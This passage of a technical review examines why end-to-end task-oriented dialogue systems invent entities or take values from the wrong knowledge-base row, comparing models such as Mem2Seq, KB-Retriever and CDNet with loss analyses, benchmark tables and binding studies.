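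This explains the address in the Chef Chu's reply but not the name, since nothing in a request for a grocery store suggests a Chinese restaurant. Most likely, the attention model failed to pick out any row and defaulted to a name common in replies of that form. The name then became the decoder's next input, and the decoder produced the memorized address.

### What a network should do when it cannot read the table

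Training would favour a guess even in a network with no memories to fall back on. Suppose a distance takes one of five values with equal probability, and the network cannot get it from the KB. For each word of the human reply, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave that word. If the network gives the five values probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_5$, its average loss is

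$$-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{v=1}^{5} \ln q_v \;\geq\; \ln 5 \approx 1.61,$$

and it reaches that minimum only by giving every value exactly 20%. The alternatives compare as follows:

| What the network does | Average loss | Greedy decoding writes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the right cell, with certainty | 0 | the right value |
| Gives each value 20% | 1.61 | one value, right 20% of the time |
| Gives one value 96% and the others 1% each | 3.69 | that value, right 20% of the time |
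| Gives "I'm not sure" 50% and each value 10% | 2.30 | "I'm not sure" |

The last row matters most for invention. The people who wrote the replies could see the KB, so in this example they never wrote "I'm not sure", and any probability the network gives those words raises its loss. Giving them half the probability adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A network that can't see the KB therefore minimizes its loss by spreading its probability evenly over the possible distances. Greedy decoding then picks one of them, and the reply is as fluent as if the network had read the distance in the KB.

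Suppose instead that a café has the same address in 90% of the KBs, with the other 10% divided evenly among four alternatives. A network that ignores the table and reproduces these frequencies has an average loss of 0.46 and is right nine times out of ten. Learning to read the table could reduce its loss by only another 0.46, compared with 1.61 for the distances. The more often a memorized answer is right, the less training pushes the network to read the table instead, and the harder it is to detect memorization in a test that uses the same places.

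### Tests with unfamiliar entities

Testing a system on unfamiliar names can show whether it looks entities up in the knowledge base or recalls them from training. The simulated bAbI restaurant data were built for this, with a knowledge base split into halves that share no entries. One half supplies the training dialogues and an ordinary test set, and the other supplies a second test set of unfamiliar restaurants. In full-length conversations, Mem2Seq with six memory passes got every reply right in 69.6% of the ordinary test dialogues and 2.3% of those with unfamiliar restaurants.

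Per-dialogue accuracy fell much further than per-reply accuracy, which dropped from 97.9% to 84.5%. A dialogue counts as correct only if every system reply is correct, and these dialogues average 18.4 system replies. If errors were independent, a per-reply accuracy of 97.9% would make about 68% of dialogues fully correct ($0.979^{18.4}$), and 84.5% would make about 4.5% fully correct. The actual figures are close to these estimates.

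The plain Seq2Seq model's results are stronger evidence of memorization. Although the model cannot copy, it completed 81.5% of dialogues about familiar restaurants without an error, more than Mem2Seq did, but none of the dialogues about unfamiliar ones.

Raghu and colleagues found that Mem2Seq's result depended on how its designers, Madotto and colleagues, had arranged the data. Mem2Seq can copy only the object of a triple, and in the bAbI data a restaurant's name is always the subject. Madotto and colleagues had swapped subject and object in the rating triples, which made the names available for copying. When Raghu and colleagues retrained Mem2Seq on the original triples, it still got 97.7% of replies right with familiar restaurants. With unfamiliar ones, its accuracy dropped from 84.5% to 75.6%, and it completed no dialogue correctly. Taking familiar names from the vocabulary worked as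 well as copying them, so the ordinary test could not show which the network was doing.

Raghu and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on dialogues written by people. They used the In-Car data and CamRest, a set of 676 restaurant conversations, and replaced a growing share of the entities with new names throughout the test dialogues. Crowd workers marked which replies conveyed the information the user needed. The table gives the number of useful replies per hundred:

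| Model | CamRest, original names | CamRest, half new | In-Car, original names | In-Car, half new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Seq2Seq | 46 | 26 | 35 | 22 |
| Seq2Seq with copying | 27 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
| Mem2Seq | 51 | 35 | 38 | 26 |
| BossNet | 77 | 80 | 36 | 51 |

Plain Seq2Seq's useful replies fell by more than a third on both datasets, but its grammar scores rose slightly, from 2.24 to 2.28 out of 3 on CamRest and from 2.38 to 2.44 on In-Car. In a bAbI conversation with only new names, a user wanted an affordable Vietnamese restaurant in Tokyo, and plain Seq2Seq recommended a moderately priced British one in London from its training data.

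The results of BossNet, Raghu and colleagues' own network, did not fall. Two features explain most of this. Its encoder reads each utterance and each triple in order, so the vector for an unfamiliar word also reflects the words around it. An extra term in the loss trains the network to copy every word that occurs in the KB, even if the word is also in the vocabulary. Removing this term lowered accuracy on full-length bAbI conversations from 97.3% to 94.3% with familiar restaurants, and from 91.7% to 66.7% with unfamiliar ones. The rise from 36 to 51 on In-Car calls for some caution because the workers judged a fresh sample of 50 dialogues in each condition. Still, BossNet's automatic scores on CamRest rose similarly, and Raghu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to unfamiliar names being a clear signal that the network has to copy.

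A model can score lower on new names without inventing more entities. In another bAbI example, the system had recommended one of four unfamiliar Thai restaurants and the user asked for its address. BossNet, Mem2Seq and the copying version of Seq2Seq all gave the address of a different one of the four, which is a wrong-row value. Raghu and colleagues explain that when the KB contains several unfamiliar restaurants, the network cannot tell them apart and has to pick at random. Only plain Seq2Seq invented an address, again for a restaurant in London.

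Memorized values can also enter the belief state, before the system writes its reply. *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (Qian, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) examined MultiWOZ, a widely used benchmark of more than 10,000 conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and other services. Cambridge is the destination in half of the train dialogues, although the dataset has 13 train destinations. The value for whether a hotel should have internet is "yes" 10,023 times, "no" 326 times and "free" 9 times, so a program that always recorded "yes" would be right about 97% of the time.

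In one example from Qian and colleagues, a user looking for a train had named only a day, Wednesday. SimpleTOD, a system built on the language model GPT-2, recorded Wednesday but also added Cambridge as the destination, which nobody had mentioned. The usual test set has the same imbalance among entities as the training data, so it rewards such guesses. Qian and colleagues made a version in which every entity was new, and the best trackers' joint goal accuracy, the share of turns with every slot right, dropped by 29%. They left the training data unchanged, arguing that some of the imbalance reflects the real world and can help a system that has few examples to learn from.

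### When the training replies have no support in the KB

So far, the right answer was in the KB during training and the network had a choice between reading and remembering. Some training dialogues leave it no choice. Networks such as BossNet compute the probability of the next word $y$ as a mixture,

$$P(y) = g\,P_{vocab}(y) + (1-g)\,P_{copy}(y),$$

where $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network sets at each step. If the human reply names a restaurant that is nowhere in the KB or the conversation, $P_{copy}(y)$ is zero and the loss becomes $-\ln g - \ln P_{vocab}(y)$. Training can reduce it only by moving $g$ towards the vocabulary or by making that restaurant more probable there. Both changes make the network more likely to write an entity from memory next time. BossNet's extra loss term gives no protection here, because it treats any word missing from the KB as ordinary language.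 Mem2Seq learns the same lesson outright, because its training target for such a word is the sentinel.

Even carefully collected data contain weakly supported statements. The human who answered the request for hot tea said that Coupa "is nearby", but in that dialogue's knowledge base Coupa is 6 miles away, and Palo Alto Cafe, which also serves tea, is 1 mile away.

A more common cause is that databases change. Saley, Das and colleagues (2023) point out in *DKAF* that companies often store past conversations but not the state of the database at the time of each one, so developers pair old conversations with the latest database. If an agent once recommended La Margherita, and the restaurant has since become fully booked and been removed from the database, the network learns to recommend a restaurant that is not in the database. The network also learns to ignore database entries when, for example,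 an agent once said that no Italian restaurant was free but the latest database lists one.

To measure the harm, Saley and colleagues used customer check-in times from Yelp to simulate restaurants filling up and reopening in the bAbI data. This left 35.8% of the training dialogues inconsistent with the final KB, while the test dialogues stayed consistent with their own KBs. SimpleTOD, which they had adapted to work without belief-state labels, completed 90.6% of the test dialogues correctly, and GLMP completed 73.6%.

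The proposed remedy, DKAF, reconstructs a knowledge base for each training dialogue. One model extracts missing rows from what the agent said, a second deletes rows that make the agent's replies less probable, and a third fills in values that nobody mentioned, such as ratings. The share of inconsistent dialogues fell to 2.8%, and SimpleTOD's accuracy rose to 99.2%.

DKAF improved SimpleTOD much more on a harder version of bAbI. Restaurant names in bAbI normally include the rating, as in "resto_rome_cheap_thai_2stars", so SimpleTOD could compare ratings without consulting the KB. After Saley and colleagues replaced the ratings in the names with random letters, SimpleTOD completed 49.7% of dialogues without DKAF and 88.6% with it. Removing row insertion, the DKAF step that restores missing restaurants such as La Margherita, lowered the completion rate to 62.3%, a bigger drop than removing either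 of the other steps caused. Some of that drop is indirect, because the models for the other two steps need the inserted rows for training.

Hand-written rules removed every contradiction in the first version, but they deleted 1,014 rows, compared with DKAF's 207, and accuracy fell to 53.1%, far below SimpleTOD's accuracy with no repair. The agents in these dialogues recommend restaurants in order of rating, and with so many rows gone, the network could no longer learn that order from the tables. These accuracies count every kind of mistake, so they measure the total effect of bad pairings, not the number of invented restaurants.

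### Putting the KB into the parameters on purpose

If a network is going to memorize anyway, one could train it to memorize the whole database correctly. Madotto, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2020) tried this with GPT-2 in *Learning Knowledge Bases with Parameters for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*. They turned training dialogues into templates much like GLMP's sketches, wrote a database query for each template, and filled the template once with each row the query returned. Using the CamRest database, they generated 32,361 dialogues from 161 templates. After training on these dialogues, GPT-2 answered with only the conversation as input.

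Training GPT-2 on generated dialogues worked well for databases that stay the same. On full-length bAbI conversations, it raised the share of ordinary test dialogues that GPT-2 completed from 31.0% to 99.9%. On the second test set, the share rose from 0% to 94.9%, but the generated dialogues had covered the restaurants in that set, so they were no longer unfamiliar. On CamRest, human judges found 83.5% of the entities in GPT-2's replies correct with the generated data, compared with 70.4% when it received rows from the knowledge base as input instead and 66.7% when it had neither.

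On In-Car, GPT-2 without any KB reached an entity F1 of 39.1, above Mem2Seq's 33.4, although it was not given the tables or trained on the generated dialogues. Madotto and colleagues took this as a sign that the training and test KBs overlap considerably, and the constant addresses support that reading. The score was also helped by calendar and weather, where GPT-2 scored above 50 and repeating the driver's own words often earns points. In navigation it scored 23.4, compared with 48.4 when it was given the table and 53.5 with the KB in its parameters.

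In-Car KBs differ from one dialogue to the next, so for each test conversation the researchers had to generate new dialogues from its table and train GPT-2 further on them before producing a reply. This took an average of 469 generated dialogues for a navigation table and 6,629 for a weather table, which covered seven cities and was used to answer only a question or two. If a row changed in a deployed system, the old fact would remain in the parameters until someone retrained the network.

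The size of the knowledge graph was the other obstacle. For a dataset about films, books, music and sport, the graph has about 100,000 entities, and filling all the templates would have produced over a billion dialogues. The researchers cut the graph to 5,691 entities and sampled from the possible dialogues. Precision on entities absent from the original training dialogues rose from 0.66% to 2.11%, while the wording of the replies became slightly less similar to that of the human replies. GPT-2 reached only 5.55% even when its input included the correct path through the graph, so storing knowledge in the parameters was not the only difficulty.

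### General accounts of hallucination, with the table in view

The same guessing problem is at the centre of a recent theory about language models in general. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider questions whose answers follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. Each question $c$ has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and a set $E_c$ of wrong ones. The singleton rate $sr$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer. With at least 99% probability, the error rate of any model trained on these examples satisfies

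$$\mathrm{err} \geq sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at one probability threshold. It compares how often the model and the training data produce answers whose probability under the model is above that threshold. Ordinary training tends to make $\delta$ small.

The bound depends on the singleton rate because of an estimate due to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample occur only once, then roughly a fifth of the next questions will concern people who do not appear in the sample. For these people, the model has 364 wrong dates to choose from and no information that favors the right one. With $sr = 0.2$ and a hundred million examples, the bound is about 18% minus $\delta$. With one million examples it is below 8%, because the third term rises to nearly 12 percentage points. Kalai and Vempala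 (2023) had proved a related bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but it did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

This bound applies to a network answering from its parameters, not to one with a KB in its prompt. In an enormous collection of In-Car dialogues where every driver asks for a distance and each distance takes one of five values, nearly every random table would be new. Nearly every prompt would therefore occur once, and the singleton rate would be close to 1. Each question has four wrong answers, so the second term subtracts 2/4, and the bound would put the error rate at about 50% or more when $\delta$ is zero. Yet a short program that looks up the right cell would have a $\delta$ of zero and make no errors. The bound fails here because the theorem assumes that the answer is independent of everything in the question, while this question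 includes the KB, which contains the answer.

Another of Kalai and colleagues' results does carry over. It concerns models that are too weak for the task, whether or not the task has a pattern. They treat a model as a judge of whether an answer is valid, which it accepts if it gives the answer more than some threshold probability. Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest error rate that any model of a given type can achieve as such a judge, when half the answers are right and half are random wrong ones. With $C$ options and one right answer per question,

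$$\mathrm{err} \geq 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}.$$

A network that cannot read the table can do no better than chance at judging distances, so $\mathrm{opt}$ is one half. With five possible distances, the error rate is at least $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5$, or 80%, matching the 20% accuracy in the earlier example. For a network that can read the table, $\mathrm{opt}$ may be zero, which makes the bound zero too. When the facts are in the prompt, the theory therefore attributes invention to poor reading rather than missing knowledge.

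Kalai and colleagues also argue that most tests encourage guessing, because a right answer scores one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t = 0.5$, guessing at random among five values scores $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ points on average, and abstaining scores zero.

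The bAbI accuracy score counts only exact matches with the expected reply, so a wrong entity gets the same zero as any other mismatch. Entity F1 deducts something for a wrong entity, but not always enough to discourage guessing. An extra guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than about half the current F1. Mem2Seq scores 33.4, so it would gain on average from any guess with a better than 16.7% chance, including a blind pick from five distances, which has a 20% chance. A system that scored 60 would need a better than 30% chance.

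Kalai and colleagues note that a model with a search tool or a database still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing useful. But they argue that hallucination is not inevitable, since a program with a fixed list of questions and answers that otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The rule-based dialogue systems of earlier decades were close to this.

Modern chat models sometimes decline to answer, and Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause inside the model in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and sorted these into entities whose attributes the model could recall and entities for which it got everything wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal vectors into a small number of meaningful directions. Some directions were active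 almost only on the familiar entities and others almost only on the unfamiliar ones. One of the directions for unfamiliar entities responded to "20 Angry Men" but not to the real film *12 Angry Men*.

When the researchers strengthened the "unfamiliar" direction in the smaller model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, but it also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "familiar" direction, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player about whom it had previously declined to answer. The "unfamiliar" direction appears to work by weakening the attention that normally carries an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

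These signals concern what the model can recall from its parameters, and the questions came without a table. When an assistant has a KB in its prompt, recognizing a name is a poor guide to whether the answer is available. Whole Foods is famous, but only the KB has its distance from the driver. The KB also has a complete row for Sigona Farmers Market, which may be obscure. If the same mechanism operated unchanged in such an assistant, it would encourage the model to answer from memory about Whole Foods and to decline to answer about Sigona Farmers Market.

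## Real values taken from the wrong database row

When a driver asked for a place with hot tea, Mem2Seq offered a choice between Palo Alto Cafe and Coupa and gave the distance to each as 6 miles. The knowledge base that Madotto and colleagues print with this reply lists Coupa at 6 miles and Palo Alto Cafe at 1 mile. Mem2Seq gave Palo Alto Cafe a real distance from the wrong row, so the driver could not tell from the reply that it was five miles closer than Coupa.

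Checking that each entity in a reply occurs somewhere in the KB wouldn't catch this error. Checking that all the values come from one row isn't enough either. When another driver asked about a tennis activity, the attention model answered "Your lab appointment is on Tuesday at 11am". The calendar does have a lab appointment then, so the answer is true, but the driver hadn't asked about it. In a reply about one thing, all the values have to come from the row the user asked about.

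### Two choices or one

Mem2Seq stores every cell of the KB as a separate triple and searches all of them again for each word it writes. Suppose that a network with seven rows to choose from takes the name from the right row in 80% of conversations, and the distance from the right row in 80%. Suppose also that its mistakes fall evenly on the other six rows, and that a mistake about the name makes a mistake about the distance no more likely. Both values are then right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of replies. A network that chose the row once, with the same 80% accuracy, and read both values from it would do better:

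| Reply | Two independent choices | One choice of row |
|---|---|---|
| Right place, its own distance | 64% | 80% |
| Right place, another place's distance | 16% | 0% |
| Wrong place, the right place's distance | 16% | 0% |
| Wrong place, a third place's distance | 3.3% | 0% |
| Wrong place, its own distance | 0.7% | 20% |

Choosing once prevents the false pairings, which make up 35% of the replies in the first column (slightly fewer in practice, because two places can be equally far away). It doesn't make the network better at finding the place, since each value is right 80% of the time under both methods. The difference between the methods grows with the number of facts in the reply. If the reply gives a name, a distance, the traffic and an address, independent choices get all four right only 41% of the time, compared with 80% for a single choice.

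The errors that remain are also easier to notice. A driver who asks for tea and is told the distance to Dominos will probably notice the mistake, but has no reason to doubt a reply that wrongly puts Palo Alto Cafe 6 miles away.

Real networks fall somewhere between the two columns. A decoder's next search depends on the words it has already written, so writing "Palo Alto Cafe" can make the café's other triples a better match. The probability that both values come from the same row is

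$$\sum_j P(\text{name from row } j)\; P(\text{distance from row } j \mid \text{name from row } j).$$

Training can raise the second factor, but a softmax over separate cells never forces it to equal one.

### The KB-Retriever

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Entity-Consistent End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue System with KB Retriever*, built a network that chooses the row once. They observed that older pipelines have little trouble with consistency, because a database query typically returns entities from a single row. In their example, a driver asks for the address of the gas station and the system replies "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct". That is the address of a children's hospital, and Valero is at 200 Alester Ave.

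The network works in four steps:

1. It adds up the vectors of all the words in the conversation to form a query. It also adds up the vectors of the cells in each row, so that every row has one vector.
2. A memory network similar to Mem2Seq's compares the query with the rows in three passes and gives each row $j$ a probability $a_j$.
3. The network keeps only the most probable row. It builds a mask with a 1 for every cell in that row and a 0 for every other cell.
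4. As the decoder writes the reply, it scores each column by comparing the column's name with its current state. It multiplies these scores by the mask and adds the results to the scores that go into the final softmax.

In the Valero conversation, only Valero's row remains after the third step. After "Valero is located at", the address then has a probability of 0.817, and the row's other four cells share the rest.

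Training the row selector is harder, because the dialogues come without labels for the rows they rely on. The researchers' first solution was a matching rule. It counts how many of a row's values appear in the whole dialogue and labels every turn with the row that has the most. Valero's row has four matches (its name, its address, "gas station" and "road block nearby"), while Teavana's has one, because there is a road block near it too. The second solution trains the selector together with the decoder. Picking the most probable row outright is not differentiable, so during training the network uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax:

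$$T_j = \frac{\exp\big((\log a_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big((\log a_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $g_j$ is random noise, and a small $\tau$ puts nearly all the weight on one row. A wrong word in the reply can now change how the network selects rows. The matching rule still gave the selector a starting point.

The researchers hired people to attach a knowledge base to every CamRest dialogue, then trained one network for CamRest and a separate one for each of the three In-Car domains. They compared their system with Mem2Seq, the older attention and copying models, and DSR, a 2018 network that scores individual knowledge base cells against a learned summary of the conversation. Human experts rated the navigation replies from 1 to 5.

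| Model | Entity F1, In-Car | Entity F1, CamRest | Consistency, navigation | Correctness, navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem2Seq | 33.4 | 42.4 | 38.1% | 4.29 |
| DSR | 51.9 | 53.6 | 70.3% | 4.59 |
| KB-Retriever, matching rule | 51.9 | 58.0 | 65.8% | 4.53 |
| KB-Retriever, Gumbel-Softmax | 53.7 | 58.6 | 72.1% | 4.64 |

Consistency is the percentage of replies with several entities in which every entity belongs to the row that the matching rule selected. Mem2Seq scores 38.1%, which is how often two independent choices would both be right if each were right about 62% of the time.

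DSR does not have to choose a single KB row, yet its replies were far more consistent than Mem2Seq's, and more consistent than those of the KB-Retriever trained with the matching rule alone. Only the jointly trained KB-Retriever beat DSR, by 1.8 percentage points. It therefore seems that better matching between the conversation and the KB can achieve much of the improvement over Mem2Seq without restricting the model to one row.

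A network restricted to one row is still consistent only 72.1% of the time. One reason is that a reply counts as inconsistent if the network picks the wrong row, even when all the values agree with one another. Another is that the mask gives cells in other rows a score of zero, which a softmax turns into a positive probability, so those cells are less likely to be chosen but not ruled out. Consistency also fell as the researchers increased the number of rows in the KB from one to five, which suggests that irrelevant rows still did some harm.

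### Replies that need several rows

Qin and colleagues checked how often a single row contains every entity in the human reply. The share was 95% in navigation, 90% in CamRest and 80% in weather. Most of the weather exceptions were replies such as "It's not rainy today", which matches no cell when the forecast is "sunny", rather than replies that needed a second row. Counting such replies as supported raises the weather figure to 99%.

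Some of the few remaining replies are ones an assistant can hardly do without. A correct version of Mem2Seq's tea reply would need the distance in Palo Alto Cafe's row (1 mile) and the one in Coupa's (6 miles). In one calendar dialogue, the human assistant says there are two appointments at 11am, one on the 8th and one on Wednesday, and asks which the driver means. That reply needs both rows, and neither contains the number "two". Answering a question about the nearest gas station requires comparing the distances in several rows, though the answer itself uses only one.

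The matching rule can also mislabel dialogues of this kind. In the grocery conversation described earlier, the assistant first offers both Whole Foods and Sigona Farmers Market, with their distances, and the driver then rules out heavy traffic. Whole Foods' row has four matches and Sigona's has five, so the rule assigns Sigona's row to every turn, including the one that offers both stores. A network trained on that label would learn to mask Whole Foods out of a reply that should mention it. The consistency measure would also count that reply as inconsistent, although everything in it is true.

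### Filtering rows instead of choosing one

CDNet, which Raghu, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Constraint based Knowledge Base Distillation in End-to-End Task Oriented Dialogs*, proposed, keeps whole rows together without limiting the reply to one of them. It compares every word $w$ in the conversation with every value $v$ in row $m$ and adds up the similarities:

$$s_m = \sum_{w}\sum_{v \in m} \cos(w, v), \qquad d_m = \frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_q e^{s_q}}.$$

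The weight $d_m$ makes the decoder more likely to copy from row $m$. CDNet computes this weight from the conversation before the reply begins, so the same rows have an advantage at every word. The decoder also recomputes its own attention to the rows at each word, so it can switch to a second row to describe a second café, but it can also switch by mistake.

The "constraint" in the title applies to the word vectors. Networks tend to learn similar vectors for entities of the same type, because such entities occur in similar sentences. Suppose a calendar has a dinner with Alex at 10am and one with Ana at 7pm, and the driver asks about dinner with Alex. Both rows get one point for "dinner", and Alex's row gets a second point for the name. If the vectors for Alex and Ana have a similarity of 0.9, Ana's row scores 1.9 and gets 48% of the weight, while Alex's scores 2 and gets 52%. If the similarity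 is zero, the weights become 27% and 73%. CDNet's training loss therefore includes the similarity between every pair of same-type entities in the KB, which pushes their vectors apart.

CDNet scored 62.9 for entity F1 on In-Car and 68.6 on CamRest, compared with 53.7 and 58.6 for the KB-Retriever. Raghu and colleagues then removed parts of the network, using a revised entity score that also counts repeated values. Without the constraint on the vectors, the score fell from 68.4 to 65.4 on CamRest, but only from 62.9 to 62.2 on In-Car. Replacing the word-by-word comparison with GLMP's global pointer score had a larger effect, lowering the score to 64.2 on CamRest and 60.6 on In-Car. Two judges also rated CDNet's In-Car replies 3.6 for appropriateness, against 3.1 and 2.9 for two rival networks. These tests show that CDNet chose better entities overall, but none measured row consistency directly,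 so they don't show how many false pairings it avoided.

### Writing the row before the reply

ECO, the system in *Autoregressive Entity Generation for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog* (Huang, Quan and Wang, 2022), writes out the relevant row as text before writing the reply. It stores the KB in its parameters, like the GPT-2 system described in the previous section. Its first decoder produces a string such as "[name] arbury lodge guesthouse [address] 82 arbury road", and its second decoder takes this string as an additional input when writing the reply.

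A trie, or prefix tree, keeps the first decoder from mixing rows. Each row of the KB is a path in the tree. At each step, the system sets the probability of every token that would not continue one of these paths to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. After the guesthouse's name and the address tag, the only path leads to 82 Arbury Road. Without the trie, ECO wrote 52 Gilbert Road in this example, because that continuation was more probable.

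The tests of ECO used MultiWOZ dialogues that stay within one service, such as hotels or trains. A turn counted as consistent if a single database row contained all the entities in both the user's utterance and the reply. ECO scored 56.84% on consistency, compared with 52.96% for a model of the same type that also stored the knowledge base in its parameters but did not write out a row before replying. The gap was much larger on a score for meeting the user's goal, where ECO got 75.37 and the other model got 61.36.

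The trie made little difference to consistency. ECO scored 56.31% without it, and the 0.53-point difference is no larger than the spread in the reported results. The trie ensures that the row exists, but not that it is the right one, and the second decoder can still write something else. The measure also gives no credit for a correct reply that lists several hotels. Huang and colleagues assumed that each turn concerns one entity and left turns involving several entities for future work. But in 54% of their test samples, more than one entity matched the user's request, so offering a choice would often be reasonable.

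### How a transformer connects a name to its value

A language model with the table in its prompt has neither a mask nor a trie. Something in its internal vectors has to indicate that "4 miles" belongs to Palo Alto Cafe and "5 miles" to The Westin. Researchers call this binding. According to Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, models do it by adding a matching tag to the vectors of things that belong together. For entity $e$ and attribute $a$ in the pair numbered $k$, the vectors are

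$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \quad\text{and}\quad f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The tags $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ don't depend on which entity or attribute the pair contains. To answer a question about an entity, the model looks for the attribute whose tag matches the entity's.

To test this, the researchers gave LLaMA 30B, a model from 2023, short texts stating that one person lives in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand, for example, and asked where each lives. They used 500 samples to estimate the average difference between the first and second tags. They then added this difference to the vector of the first country and subtracted it from that of the second, which should exchange the tags without changing the countries. They did the same with the people. The table gives the share of answers that were still correct according to the original text:

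| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random changes of equal size to both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model give each person the other's city, a deliberately induced wrong-row error. Swapping both sets made the tags match again and restored the correct answers. The random changes had almost no effect, so disruption alone cannot explain the result.

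A model could also confuse attributes without any interference if their tags were close together. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the two tags in a smaller LLaMA model with new ones. The model answered reliably when the new tags were far apart, but when they were close together its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between the two attributes. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that part of the internal vectors encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that changing this part changes which attribute the model assigns to an entity.

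Position becomes a less reliable cue in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested models with up to 20 groups of entities. The researchers transplanted internal vectors from one prompt into another so that position, the name in the question and the pointer to the answer each indicated a different group. Position largely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the others came from groups close to the indicated one. A formula combining all three signals predicted one model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

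The model made these mistakes because the researchers had made the signals from name and position conflict. When the signals agreed, it consistently gave the right answer. Filler text between the groups made the problem worse by weakening the name signal and blurring the position signal. In an ordinary table, the rows most at risk are probably those in the middle whose names aren't distinctive, such as one of several dinners in a long calendar.

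A model's vectors can contain information about a neighbouring entity without causing an error. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found in *Slot Machines* that while Qwen3-32B processes text about one character, its vectors also encode the previous character's traits, along largely separate directions. The model uses this second record to work out which character came after which, but not to answer questions such as who is tall. Sentences that require two bindings at the same word are harder. Given "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food" and a similar sentence about drinks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 struggled to work out what each person prepares, but the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could. A table written out row by row avoids this construction because each value has its own place in the text.

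Models sometimes answer wrongly even when the right answer can be recovered from their internal vectors. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested models on eight pairs of nouns and actions, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. When a model answered wrongly, a simple classifier applied to its internal vectors still found the right action 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. In a related test, shifting the vectors towards the classifier's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points, but it also made some right answers wrong. The 16 models in the main test had at most 14 billion parameters, and one of the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, already answered 97.9% correctly.

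Agents that act on records through software tools can still choose the wrong record. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes agents that emailed the wrong Alex or rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch itself. None of the models tested called a wrong tool, but models from every family acted on wrong entities. An agent that reschedules a calendar event acts on the whole record, so the event's name, date and guests stay together. Its mistakes resemble the 20% in the single-choice column of the first table, except that the agent may move the meeting or send the email before the user can object.

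## Misread dates and other wrong values in what the user asked for

When a driver asked for a football reminder on the 11th with Marie, the attention model got the activity and time right but gave the date as the 15th. The driver had stated the date in the only sentence the network had to read. An agent that moves the wrong meeting, by contrast, has chosen the wrong record from many.

Mem2Seq and Ptr-Unk, which can both copy words from the conversation, kept the 11th. Mem2Seq's reply was correct in every detail. Ptr-Unk's also had the right time, but it left out Marie and was hardly readable ("for this this on the 11th month 1pm"). Plain Seq2Seq got neither the date nor the time right. Madotto and colleagues print only one conversation of this kind, but the way these networks produce words is a reason to expect copying to help.

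### Why dates and times are easy to misread

"The 11th" and "the 15th" are entities of the same type, so a network tends to give them similar vectors. The attention model scores each word by multiplying the word's output vector $u_w$ by a vector $z$, which joins the decoder's state to the attended input. Leaving aside the constant that the network adds for each word, the right date leads the wrong one by

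$$o_{\text{11th}} - o_{\text{15th}} = (u_{\text{11th}} - u_{\text{15th}})^\top z.$$

Suppose the output vectors for the right and wrong dates have length 1 and cosine similarity $\rho$, and $z$ has length 10. The right date's score can then exceed the wrong date's by at most $10\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With a similarity of 0.9 the limit is about 4.5, which makes the right date at most 87 times as probable as the wrong one. With a similarity of 0.99 the limit is 1.4, or about four times as probable. The score difference reaches these limits only if $z$ points exactly along the difference between the two vectors. If the attention is spread over the sentence, $z$ will point elsewhere, and a wrong date that was more common in training can score higher than the right one.

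Copying avoids this comparison, but it helps less when a request contains several values of the same type, such as "move my appointment from the 11th to the 15th". *AuGPT* (Kulhánek, Hudeček et al., 2021), a paper about a dialogue system built on GPT-2, shows a belief state for a train that leaves at 15:30 and arrives by 17:15. A system that swapped those times would search for a train that arrives before it leaves and find nothing, but a request with swapped appointment dates would still look valid.

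Some requests don't state the date. In one In-Car weather conversation, a driver asks whether it will snow today in Oakland. The printed table has a forecast for every day of the week but doesn't show which day is today. The human assistant replied that it would be warm, which is Monday's forecast. The attention model replied "No there will be snow in Oakland today", although the table forecasts blizzards there only on Friday and Sunday.

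The same written date can also mean two different days, and a booking system has to choose one. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025), a study of how language models read dates, includes the question of which date falls 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. The study accepts both 18 November 1997 and 17 December 1997, because the starting date may be 5 April or 4 May.

### From "next Thursday" to a calendar date

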